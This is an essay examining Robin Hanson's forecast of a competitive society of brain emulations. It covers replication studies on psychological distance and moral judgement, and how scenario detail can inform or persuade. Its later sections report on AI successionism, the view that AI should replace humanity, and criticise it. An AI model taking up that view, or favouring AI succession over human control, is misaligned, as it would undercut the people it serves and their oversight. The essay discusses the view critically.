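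The danger also depends on how easily settlers could defend what they had reached. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to travel a long way and use a lot of resources. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The same commenter noted that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets. Bostrom and Shulman argue that em cities would be tempting to conquer. Defence might therefore fail on Earth long before anyone reached another star.

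Competition may push minds step by step towards wanting growth for its own sake, even if that seems an unlikely thing to want. An em clan might first make copies to earn money for music, then come to enjoy making copies, and finally forget the music. At each stage it would grow a little faster than clans that still cared about music. Carlsmith admits that he picked the most awkward rival from all possible values, and he sees some hope in the chance that no rival that values only growth will appear, but this gradual change could produce one.

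If locusts are the problem, a deal won't solve it. Somebody has to stop such minds from appearing or becoming powerful, perhaps by forbidding anyone to create them, or by limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Bostrom wants a singleton to do this sort of thing. Carlsmith finds the idea frightening, and it reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also doubts that anyone could foresee and control so much without halting all learning and change.

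The other possible escape is that a world of locusts would be better than it sounds. Locusts would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would be full of conscious beings. It might also be varied, as rivals kept inventing new strategies. Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty. People call a gazelle beautiful because it is so well made for running, but he doesn't find missiles beautiful, though they are also well made for their purpose, and he thinks factories are only all right. He came to regret the word "locust", which makes these minds sound like pests. He still thinks the best futures would need a lot of restraint, because a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible.

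### Can competition make minds kinder?

Millidge argues that competition often produces what its critics expect it to destroy (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, December 2025). He is discussing a future with many competing AIs, but much of the argument applies to ems.

He begins with plankton. A great many species coexist despite fierce competition in a nearly uniform ocean, where you might expect one perfect species to displace all the others. As one type becomes common, other types benefit from exploiting its weaknesses, which stops it from taking over. A single species also can't be good at everything, because energy used for one ability isn't available for another. Variety among plankton doesn't guarantee that friendship or music would survive competition, but it does count against the idea that competition always ends with identical winners.

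Millidge says that kindness and loyalty also come from competition. A group whose members help each other can beat people who fight alone. Affection holds such a group together, anger makes its members punish cheats, and play and curiosity help them learn. People don't calculate the benefit of honesty every time, so societies teach simple rules such as not stealing.

Suppose two em law firms trade work every month. If both are honest, each gains $3,000 a month. A firm that cheats gains $5,000 that month, but its partner stops trusting it, and each then gains only $1,000 a month. Over a year, an honest firm makes $36,000, while one that cheats in the first month makes $16,000. If the firms traded only once, cheating would pay better. A spur that exists for two hours will never see its client again, so it has a selfish reason to be honest only if clients remember how its clan behaved.

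Millidge thinks cooperation depends on competitors having roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, good memories, and ways to communicate and to catch cheats. They also mustn't be able to work out easily when betrayal would benefit them, or they would have no need for simple moral rules. He admits that AIs might fail to meet several of these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than the rest, and others might merge instead of cooperating. If they could read each other's minds perfectly, deception might become impossible, and many of the values that protect us against it would no longer have a purpose.

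Commenters on the talk objected that useful cooperation is not the same as friendship. One compared such cooperation to an appointment calendar, which you give up as soon as you see a better one. An ally who helps you only because it benefits them will betray you when it no longer does. Another commenter pointed out that companies can have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Humans have also learned to cooperate without becoming kind to most other animals. Someone, apparently Millidge, replied by accepting much of this and claiming only that competition can produce good things and did so in human evolution.

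The objection has less force against ems than against AI. Ems would inherit friendship from the people scanned, so it wouldn't have to arise through competition. They would care about their friends as we do, even when they gained nothing by it. For friendship to survive, it would only have to stay useful and cost employers little, so that they had no reason to remove it. Hanson's case is therefore stronger than the general claim that competition makes minds kind, at least until someone can edit friendship out of ems and sell the edited versions for less.

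In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson treats the wish to protect our values from competition as a typical forager attitude. He blames cultural drift on weak competition, and Millidge likewise says that without competitive pressure, minds tend to develop strange habits that nobody values. If they are right, ending competition would not by itself preserve our love of music. But an authority that ended competition could at least try to protect music, whereas competitors who give up an advantage to do so fall behind.

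### How anyone could find out

The dispute between Alexander and Hanson is partly about productivity, and researchers could test that part once ems exist. They could take two copies of the same lawyer, remove one copy's tendency to daydream, and compare their work over twenty subjective years, a comparison that would take about a week at a thousand times human speed. The trial would have to be long and the work varied, because the altered copy might easily do better on the first day and worse once clients brought unfamiliar problems. But running the trial would mean doing to some ems what Alexander fears, and if the altered copy did better overall, employers would learn that the alteration makes workers more productive.

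The argument about waiting needs a different test. Researchers could ask a clan that loves music to live without it for a subjective century, which would take about five weeks, and then offer it a concert hall. If nearly all its members still wanted to go, waiting might work. Historians could run a rougher test now by checking how often charitable foundations still serve their founders' purposes after several generations of managers.

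Neither test would show whether a redesigned mind still felt anything. If nobody finds a reliable way to tell, society could become the uninhabited one Bostrom describes without anyone learning which change caused it.

When people can detect a loss, the most important factor is how much faster the stripped-down minds grow than everyone else. Suppose these minds begin with 1 per cent of all resources and double their holdings each month, while everyone else's grow by a factor of 1.9. They would hold half of all resources after about seven and a half years. If everyone else's holdings grew by a factor of only 1.5, it would take 16 months. With seven and a half years, people could wait for clear evidence of harm and still have years to respond, but with 16 months they would probably have to agree on a response before the first stripped-down mind went on sale.

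## Does a detailed description improve moral judgement?

To agree on a response before the first stripped-down mind goes on sale, people will have to judge a society from descriptions alone. Short summaries of the em society repel many people. Hanson partly blames the summaries. He thinks people judge distant futures badly when they think about them in general terms, and that detail would correct this, as the title of his spring 2025 post, *Details Avoid Bias*, suggests.

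In *What About The Future Matters?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says, as he does in his book, that opinions about the distant future help people to make a good impression. Someone can say that people in 2150 should have long evenings with their families without giving up anything to make that happen. If you ask the same person about working late next Thursday, they will think about the money and who will collect the children. He expects thoughts about Thursday to follow the facts more closely, because people act on them.

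A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that we often make worse decisions up close than from a distance. We eat badly, get drunk the night before an exam, and put off opening a pension account that our employer would pay into, though we would not have planned to do any of these things. An em lawyer deciding whether to borrow money for another copy might likewise think clearly about the interest rate and never ask whether the copy's life would be worth starting.

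Hanson's argument holds only if distance makes people think abstractly, abstract thinking distorts their moral judgements, and detail removes the distortion. Psychologists have tested the effect of distance on thinking much more thoroughly than the effect of detail on moral judgement.

### Construal level theory

Hanson's distinction between "near" and "far" thinking draws on construal level theory, which says that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. A thing can be distant because it is far away in time or space, unlikely to happen, or connected with people unlike ourselves. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from the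 hotel.

According to *Morality and psychological distance*, the theory also predicts that people will rely more on values and moral rules when they judge distant events, because such principles are general. Hanson's cities are far off in time, unlikely to exist exactly as he describes them, and full of people unlike us. If the theory is right, readers will judge them by principles such as "people should have time for their families" and pay little attention to what an em's week would be like.

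To measure abstract thinking, researchers usually show people a list of actions and ask them to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door can be "putting a key in the lock", which is concrete, or "securing the house", which is abstract. In a 1998 study, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 such actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size, d, was 0.92, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. A 2006 study of 68 students in New York found an effect of 0.55 when they imagined living in a flat near Los Angeles rather than near New York.

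Hundreds of experiments followed, and a 2015 review of them found a medium-sized effect. But small studies often produce large effects by chance, and journals prefer to publish positive results. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) argued on statistical grounds that the literature contained no credible evidence for the theory, and predicted the result of a large test then in preparation.

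Calderon and colleagues ran that test. Seventy-eight laboratories recruited 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and randomly assigned them to one of four experiments. Two experiments repeated the earlier studies as closely as possible, and two adapted the same method to the other kinds of distance.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Effect in the original study | Effect in the large test |
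|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | A new flat in their own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95 or a 5 per cent chance of moving | None | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar to them or very different | None | −0.27 |

Only the effect of time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The social effect was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sound nicer and people use kinder descriptions for those who resemble them. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect disappeared.

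The questionnaire could detect a change. When researchers told people directly to think in abstract or concrete terms, their answers differed by 1.42. Participants also agreed that next year felt further away than tomorrow. But half of the earlier experiments had 70 participants or fewer, and an experiment would need nearly 5,000 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08.

A second project reached a similar result by a different method. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference report, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate with samples two and a half times as large.

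Defenders of the theory have replied in the journal that published the large test. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises the test for inattentive participants, participants tested in a language other than their own, poor translations, and instructions that made distance weak or confusing. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both find an effect of time. Inattention doesn't explain much, because the effect of time stayed at 0.08 after excluding the 17 per cent or so of participants who failed a question about the instructions. The complaints about translation and weak instructions are harder to dismiss.

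The large test also compared tomorrow with next year, while an em society is probably at least decades away, and distance might matter more over that span. Still, Hanson can't assume that people who dislike the em society do so because it is far off. They may have understood the summary and disliked the society it described.

### Are people harsher from far away or from close up?

A summary is abstract because it is short, even if distance does little to make people think abstractly. So it still matters whether abstract thinking makes moral judgements harsher.

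*Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) reports four studies suggesting that distance makes moral judgements stronger. When people imagined wrongs, such as eating one's dead dog, in the more distant future, they thought more about moral principles and less about the circumstances. They judged wrongs more severely when they imagined them further off in time or from a more distant social perspective. They also judged good deeds more favourably at a distance. If this is right, people should condemn a distant em society more than a near one for deleting spurs, and also give it more credit for its honest and loyal workers.

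Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found on the contrary that people who were thinking concretely made more extreme moral judgements than people who were thinking abstractly. In four experiments, they used a separate task to put people in one frame of mind or the other before asking for their judgements. If this holds for Hanson's readers, his details would make those who already disapprove of spurs disapprove more strongly.

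Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić tried to resolve the conflict in 2014 with four larger replications. Distance in time had no systematic effect on moral judgement. Social distance made people judge more harshly, as Eyal and colleagues had found, but so did a concrete frame of mind, as Gong and Medin had found. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that social distance makes people harsher by making them think abstractly.

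How far in the future a wrong is set may affect women's and men's judgements differently. In *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment*, undergraduates read short stories set in the near or distant future. Women judged the distant wrongs more severely than the near ones, while men judged both alike.

Moral judgement may also depend on whether a wrong is in the future or the past. Sjastad and Baumeister (2019), in *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, describe six studies by Eugene Caruso in which people judged the same wrong more harshly when it was going to happen than when it already had. This could affect Hanson's comparison between ems and our ancestors. A reader might find an em's 72-hour week intolerable and a nineteenth-century weaver's merely sad, although the hours are the same. Reacting more strongly to the em's week can be reasonable,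 because we can still do something about it, but the stronger reaction isn't evidence that the em's life is worse.

These studies all varied distance, direction in time or frame of mind. None made the comparison that matters most for Hanson's claim, between people given a short account of a society and people given a long one.

### Studies of imagined futures

Hanson's main evidence about how people judge distant societies, cited in his book, is *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), which reports eight studies with 595 people in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after one change: the climate problem had eased, abortion laws were looser, marijuana was legal or, in five of the studies, various religious groups had become more powerful. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, education, technology, and people's character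 and values.

The researchers compared these ratings with what the same people wanted to do now, such as act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician. Only the expectation that people in 2050 would be warmer and more moral predicted present attitudes consistently across the studies. Hanson infers that warmth and morality are what people care about most in a future society.

The study shows only which expectations go with support for a change. The support may come first, since someone who already wants legal marijuana may expect its users to be friendly for that reason. Hanson himself says he is not very happy with the statistics, and notes that the studies covered only a few kinds of change. All the participants also imagined the same year, 2050. The researchers would have needed a group who imagined the same changes next year to test whether people focus on warmth because that year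 is distant, and a group with much more to read to test whether detail would broaden their concerns.

Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) quotes Bain's advice, based on his results, to build community into policy proposals, even those about something else, because this wins broader support. He pointed to Salina, a conservative city in Kansas, where campaigners got residents to save energy by talking about improving the city instead of about climate change. An author could do the same for ems by mentioning early on that they are loyal to their teams. According to HR Career's *Australians see unfriendly future*, Bain also found that people in Australia, China and Japan expect their societies to become more skilled but less friendly. If the forecast about ems is sound, their loyalty is relevant information and may correct a false expectation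 of this kind. But it would make the em society more appealing whether or not it made up for the society's faults.

Other experiments changed what people read about the future. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not think human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but left some survivors. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when the description said that humanity would otherwise go on to have a wonderful future.

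So a few extra sentences can change a moral judgement a great deal. People learned something new from those sentences about what extinction would destroy, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds. The study shows that the content of a description matters, but it doesn't show that vividness or length improves judgement. Likewise, learning that ems can take paid holidays should make you think better of their lives, even if you learn it from a table.

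*Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read a positive account of an ecological society in 2050 that no longer burned fossil fuels. Afterwards they found such a future easier to imagine, thought their own actions would do more to bring it about, and were more willing to act. These results suggest that the account was persuasive, but they don't show whether it made readers better judges of that society, because an equally vivid account of its drawbacks might have moved them the other way.

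Of these studies, a student thesis by Gittelson (2025) comes closest to testing vividness, and it found little effect. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that people imagine distant futures less vividly, and that vivid imagining makes people more helpful, so a vivid story might lead people to do more for future generations. Gittelson divided 259 people into three groups. One read about a young friend or relative living through a devastating storm in the future, another read the same story about nobody in particular, and the third read plain facts about climate change. Everyone then had chances to give money to a climate charity. The groups made about the same proportion of charitable choices. People's sense of the risk rose overall, but the rise was statistically significant only among those who had read the facts. Among people who imagined a friend or relative, those who felt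 closer to that person gave more, though this may be because generous people feel closer to others.

These studies give Hanson no good evidence that detail makes people judge distant societies better. They don't rule it out either, because a story about a storm differs from a book about an economy, and a single thesis isn't conclusive.

### What detail can put right

Hanson can give a simpler argument for detail that doesn't depend on any theory of distance. A summary leaves gaps, and readers fill them with whatever its words bring to mind. Many people who are told that ems are poor will picture hunger and damp rooms, but Hanson expects ems to have neither. A reader who objects to the em society because of hunger is making a factual mistake that one sentence would correct.

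Detail can also expose problems. "Ems make short-lived copies for routine tasks" sounds like an office procedure. Many readers will feel differently when they learn that each copy has the memories of a whole life and could have gone on living. *Up Close & Personal*, a study of moral dilemmas, notes that such dilemmas usually have little detail or context, which may make people more willing to accept sacrifices for the greater good because the stories stir less emotion. Hanson's most effective argument for the em society, that it would contain trillions of lives worth living, is also very abstract. If a lack of detail makes a sacrifice easier to accept, readers should be as suspicious of their calm about adding up trillions of lives as they are of their disgust at a summary.

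The useful details are those that could change a reasonable person's verdict, so the length of a description is a poor guide to how much it helps. How far apart two ems can be and still meet comfortably in virtual reality helps explain the shape of their cities, but has little bearing on whether those cities should exist. Whether an em can turn down a job without being switched off matters a great deal, and takes only a line to state.

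### How detail misleads

Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each one makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, people read a description of Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Experts make the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

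Suppose a description of em life has 20 details, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all 20 are right is about 12 per cent, and it falls to about 1 per cent if each detail has an 80 per cent chance. Hanson knows this and gives his full scenario odds of less than one in a thousand, but readers who have spent a week reading the scenario may give little weight to a number in the introduction.

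A detailed description can distort moral judgement because readers judge the version they have pictured. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that ems would work among cheerful friends and a 40 per cent chance that they would spend their days dreading mistakes. Someone deciding whether to allow an em society should weigh both possibilities, but a vivid account of the cheerful office lets the reader forget the less pleasant one, even if the author has stated the odds correctly.

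The author also chooses which details to include. Hanson's em plumber remembers years of short shifts and long evenings. Alexander's em surgeon operates until it is tired, then the hospital deletes it and starts another. Both stories rely on the ability to make short-lived copies, and both could be accurate. Hanson takes the point of view of the plumber who continues, while Alexander takes that of an observer counting the deleted surgeons.

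Hanson himself warned about detail in *Beware Detached Detail*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He suggests that because people trust concrete thoughts more than grand principles, we have learned to dress up our principles in concrete detail that has no effect on how we live. Religions, for example, use incense and stained glass. A film lets us feel that we would have freed slaves or fought the Nazis, without requiring us to do anything now. A girl may picture her wedding vividly while ignoring every real wedding she has been to. Hanson calls such detail "detached". The details you notice when you check traffic before crossing a street are attached, because you will get hurt if you get them wrong. Commenters added that magicians fool us with details that only seem relevant, and that people trust a memory more when it is detailed.

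By this test, *The Age of Em* does only partly well. Nobody can check its details against experience, but many of them have to fit physics or economics. If Hanson had the speed of signals wrong, an engineer could correct him. The details that matter most morally are much less constrained. He predicts that a spur nearing its end will think about forgetting rather than dying, and he supports this with an argument about which attitudes would spread. But no reader has been a spur, and none will face consequences for being wrong about how it feels. A reader reassured by the spur's calm is in much the same position as a cinemagoer who feels sure they would have freed the slaves.

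Readers can also mistake familiarity for approval. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even if they have learned nothing good about them. Someone who has read 400 pages about ems knows their slang, offices and funerals, and may be harder to shock. Hanson would say that the shock came from ignorance, but shock can also fade through habit, as it does for people who work in abattoirs. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied reactions to a story about a scientist who uploads his own mind. People who knew more science fiction approved of the upload more, while people who were more easily disgusted by sex condemned it more. Science fiction may have taught its fans to think clearly about uploading, or just made the idea familiar. It's also possible that people who like strange ideas read more science fiction.

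Armstrong complained that Hanson's presentation flatters the default outcome, the one we get if nobody does much to change course. Hanson describes that outcome at book length, but gives a world with a limit on copying only a few sentences, mostly about the government it would need. Readers therefore see daily life in one world and little besides the government in the other. This may be because Hanson's method makes the default easier to describe, not because he favours it. Economists know a lot about what people do when they compete, but much less about what a world authority would decide after it had stopped them. A fair comparison would still need an equally detailed book about the world with limited copying, one that described a lawyer's week in a city with only 4,000 lawyers as closely as Hanson describes one in his crowded city.

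### One working day, told three times

Here is a day in the life of an invented em lawyer, first in abstract terms.

> A skilled worker in a competitive economy spends half of each day working for low pay. She uses temporary copies of herself for routine tasks. She is satisfied with her life.

Next comes the same day in concrete terms, from the inside.

> The lawyer wakes rested and drinks her coffee facing the sea. A clause has bothered her for two days, and just before lunch she sees how to fix it. Marta, who has shared her office for forty years, laughs at her for shouting. Six copies of her have gone off to check the schedules, and by evening their notes are on her desk. She plays cards with friends and loses.

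The last version is also concrete, but from the outside.

> A rack in a cooled building runs a program scanned from a woman who is now dead. One of the program's days lasts 86 seconds. In that time the firm starts six copies, runs each for about seven seconds, then deletes it. The firm keeps this version because it drafted more contracts than the forty others the firm tried. The program stops if nobody pays for the hardware.

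These accounts are consistent with each other. Only the abstract one mentions low pay or says outright that she is satisfied, and her satisfaction may be the most important fact about her. But it doesn't indicate what her satisfaction consists of or whether the firm selected her for it. It also makes the copies sound like objects rather than people.

The inside version adds the friend, the joke and the pleasure of solving a problem, which a reader needs to see why she might be glad to exist. It leaves out that she can't afford to stop, and it leaves out half of the day's work. She works 12 hours, and six copies work another two hours each. An account from inside one of those copies would be just as concrete and true. The copy sits down with the third schedule, remembering the morning's coffee and knowing that she won't be at the card game. She finds one mistake and writes it down before her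 existence ends after two hours.

The outside version adds the deletions, the forty rejected versions and the threat of being switched off, facts that bear on whether anybody has wronged her. But a "program" that "stops" doesn't sound like somebody who could have a good day, so a reader may come away agreeing with Caplan that nobody is there, without having heard an argument for it. Any life looks bleak when described in this style. You could describe a nurse who loves her job as an organism that gives a hospital 12 hours of labour a day and breaks down unless it is fed.

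An author could reduce the effect of choosing by describing moments picked at random from all the hours that ems live, including those of spurs. In the lawyer's case, half of the working hours would come from copies that end the same day. In Hanson's plumbing example, more than 99 per cent of the hours would be spent plumbing, and the long evenings would hardly appear. Random moments would show how ems spend their time, but they could miss what connects the parts of a life, such as forty years of sharing an office. Readers would also need descriptions of some whole lives, also chosen at random.

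### An experiment to tell information from persuasion

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the em society agree on a list of 40 statements about it from Hanson's forecast. Each then writes ten pages that use every statement and add no new claims about what happens. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to read the plain list, the supporter's pages or the opponent's pages. The volunteers then rate the em society from 0 to 10 and answer questions about the facts.

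If people who read the list rate it 4 on average, and readers of each longer version rate it about 6, concrete writing has moved readers in the same direction whoever wrote it. If the supporter's readers rate it 6 and the opponent's rate it 2, the two writers have persuaded their readers, since both groups had the same facts. The answers to the questions about the facts would show whether the longer versions at least helped people understand and remember them.

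Agreement between the two groups could still come from familiarity with ems. To check this, another group could read ten equally vivid pages about a society that nearly everyone considers terrible, such as one that depends on galley slaves, while a comparison group reads only a list of facts about it. If the vivid pages make people more tolerant of that society too, the researchers should attribute some of the rise in approval of ems to familiarity.

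Researchers could also change single facts. Half of the readers in each group might learn that an em can stop work and keep running, and the other half that it can't. Separately, half might read about a lawyer with a name and half about "the lawyer". Of these two changes, only the right to stop ought to matter. If detail improves judgement, readers of the longer versions should respond more to the right to stop than readers of the list do, but no more to the name. The researchers should also record hope and fear, which Daysh, Thomas and colleagues studied as ways imagined utopias and dystopias might move people to act. If the name changed ratings mainly by making readers more hopeful, that would look like persuasion.

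The study would need many more people than the early work on distance. Researchers need nearly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 between them. The three main groups alone would require about 1,200 people, and the groups with changed facts would add to that total.

None of this would show whether detail helps people understand an unfamiliar life more accurately, but researchers could test that on lives that already exist. Some countries have chosen conscripts by lottery, so those conscripts, unlike volunteers or ems whom employers have selected, were not in the army because the life suited them. Researchers could ask them several times a day how they felt, then have civilians predict the answers after reading either a summary of army life or a detailed account. If the detailed account led to better predictions, that would be a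 good reason to want detail about ems too, provided the details were accurate. The researchers would again need accounts by several authors, because a recruiting officer and a deserter would describe different parts of the day.

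## How the scenario is used in arguments about the long-run future

How accurate a description of em life needs to be depends on its use. Writers on the long-run future use scenarios like Hanson's as a baseline for what would happen without regulation, as a counterexample to the belief that growth and evolution lead to good outcomes, as a test of what someone values, and as an analogy for other successors to humanity, such as AI. A forecast too unreliable for economic planning may still be a good counterexample.

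### What happens if nobody intervenes

On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson said he expects competition to stay strong, and called it one of the most robust things we can use to predict outcomes in strange worlds. If he is right, a forecast based on competition gives people a baseline for judging policies. In the hypothetical lawyer example, a tax on those who never take time off cuts their total pay from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. To calculate that $500 million cost of the lawyers' free time, someone must first work out what would happen without the tax.

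Even a baseline scenario includes rules. Hanson's ems own property and sign contracts, so somebody has to enforce their property rights and agreements. If courts refused to enforce loans taken out to make copies, fewer lenders would finance copying and it would slow down. Calling the baseline "what happens naturally" therefore assumes a particular set of laws, and people who prefer a different set are not interfering with nature.

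A baseline also needs the right starting assumptions, and the assumption that ems will arrive before AI now looks wrong. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson says that robots may take centuries to become better than humans at almost all tasks, but that almost all pay for work will then go to robots or their owners. The forecast that humans will lose their wages could therefore hold even if nobody uploads a brain. But the forecasts about clans, spurs and slow retirement depend on workers having human minds, so they would be of little use in predicting a world of AI workers.

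### A counterexample to faith in growth

The lawyers are a counterexample to the claim that economic growth always makes workers richer, because their total pay rises twentyfold while each lawyer's pay falls by 95 per cent. A counterexample to a general rule only has to be possible, so you can accept this one without believing that uploads are coming.

The em society is a convincing counterexample to the claim that growth always leads to a good society only for people who think the em society is bad, and Hanson doesn't. Bostrom's uninhabited society, an economy in which nobody feels anything, is a better counterexample because hardly anyone thinks it would be good. But it shows only that evolution can lead to a terrible outcome, and someone could still think that it usually doesn't.

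In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a future of abundance risks moral catastrophe, because an excellent future is a narrow target. Showing that many things have to go right at once would support this claim. If an excellent future required five independent things, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of getting all five would be only about 17 per cent. The em society suggests one thing that could go wrong in a very rich world, namely the treatment of the minds doing the work. But no number of bad scenarios could establish the claim, since people can invent good ones just as easily.

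### A test of what someone values

People can react in opposite ways to the same future. A commenter on *Why you don't believe in Xhosa prophecies* was puzzled that a future of human uploads was presented as an example of things going badly, because it sounded to them like the best possible way for humanity to have avoided doom for more than a century.

You can find out what an optimist and a pessimist about this future disagree on by changing one feature of it at a time. If the pessimist would be happy with uploads as long as nobody had to become one, they object to the pressure to upload. If only restoring biological bodies would satisfy them, they object to uploading itself. This can show what people care about and whether they are consistent, but not whether they care about the right things.

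Hanson has suggested a similar exercise in reverse, asking readers who want to appreciate a future with AI to imagine one in which people somehow permanently prevent any AI that might take control. A reader who dislikes both futures is probably comparing each with a third that nobody has described.

### Hanson on AIs as descendants

Hanson asked readers not to disown their em descendants, minds copied from human brains, too quickly. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that future human-level AIs will also be "literally our descendants".

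Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks most human ones have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, laughter, art, markets and law. If AIs pass these on when they help to build better AIs, they will be carrying our genes in this sense. Evolution made us wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but it generally favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He concludes that people who want to fight future AIs for being strange are making a "huge evolutionary mistake".

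He compares them to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, because people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to oppose, and future settlers would be our descendants too.

Some critics replied that AIs have no DNA, so they can be our descendants only metaphorically. Hanson answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that the general theory of natural selection applies to anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency, whether or not it has DNA. If your novel inspires another author to write one like it, both that author and the new novel are your descendants. Technically, so are the pebbles set moving by a pebble you kick, though that line of descent soon ends. Hanson would most indulge descendants who inherit a lot from us, need our support, do little harm to our other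 descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well on all four.

One reader objected that Hanson hadn't explained why we should care about having AI descendants. This is the main problem with his argument. We can't infer what we should want from what natural selection favours. People who use contraception, for example, are often acting against what selection favours, and few of us think they have done anything wrong.

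The comparison with space also stops being useful once AIs exist, because the people alive at the time would have to live alongside them. Hanson accepts that it might make sense to take sides between Earth and space once both have inhabitants. But people who expect a powerful rival in their lifetime have good reason to prepare before it arrives. Even by Hanson's criteria, there would be little reason to indulge an AI that killed our children.

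### Should humans accept being succeeded?

Hanson asks people to let AIs adapt and choose what to become. AI successionists go further and say we should hand the world over to AI, even if humanity dies out. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds symposia about creating what he calls a "worthy successor". According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

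Sigal Samuel attended one of these events in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should let AI take over if it could spread the flame much further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive. He thought the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AIs have learned from human writing.

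Samuel objects that things are only ever valuable to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a fair reply to people who claim to rank species on behalf of the universe. But if AIs could feel, their lives would be valuable to them too, and her principle gives us no way to weigh those lives against ours. She is open to humanity changing, but thinks humanism needs a better account of which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

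Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, quotes Hanson's argument with approval and says that both supporters and opponents of radical change often wrongly assume that when new forms of life evolve, they must wipe out older ones. Bacteria found new places to live after more complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. So a successor doesn't have to replace us. These examples are less reassuring about any particular successor, because Ćirković picked groups that survived, whereas farmers displaced many foragers.

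Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. Most people who work on advancing AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but almost nobody wants to see themselves as the villain. The thought of becoming obsolete is also sad. Kulveit thinks both discomforts go away if you believe that AI is our rightful heir and that you are helping it arrive. Successionists can build this belief out of existing ideas, for example that humans are just cruel apes, that preferring humans to AIs is a kind of bigotry, that AIs are our children, and that nobody can stop them anyway.

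None of this shows that successionism is false, and someone could explain the wish to keep humans in charge in much the same way. Kulveit therefore lists separate objections. The best is that successionists argue that humans might one day have good reason to hand over to some successor, then behave as if they had shown that the successors we will get if we do nothing are good. Defenders of an em society could easily make the same mistake. Even if you could design an em city that you would be proud to leave the world to, that wouldn't justify the city that competition produces.

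Kulveit also argues that people could first become much wiser, individually and as a society, and that replacing humanity might be impossible to undo. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has also featured Joe Carlsmith, who takes the less drastic view that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

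### Where ems and AIs differ

Unlike an AI, an em has to begin as a particular human mind. Training an AI on the writing of billions of people gives it far more to imitate than one person's diary would, but it doesn't continue any of their lives. The researcher who thought the human spirit would live on in AI was relying on something closer to this kind of imitation than to an upload.

*Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host congratulated his guests on being in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds instead. But a child is a new person, whereas an upload is meant to continue an existing one, and an AI might be neither.

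Some arguments about ems apply to AIs, but the more comforting ones mostly don't.

| Argument about ems | Does it apply to AIs? |
|---|---|
| Cheap copying pushes pay down to running costs | Yes, if people can copy AI workers cheaply |
| Politicians could copy their supporters | Yes, if AIs get votes |
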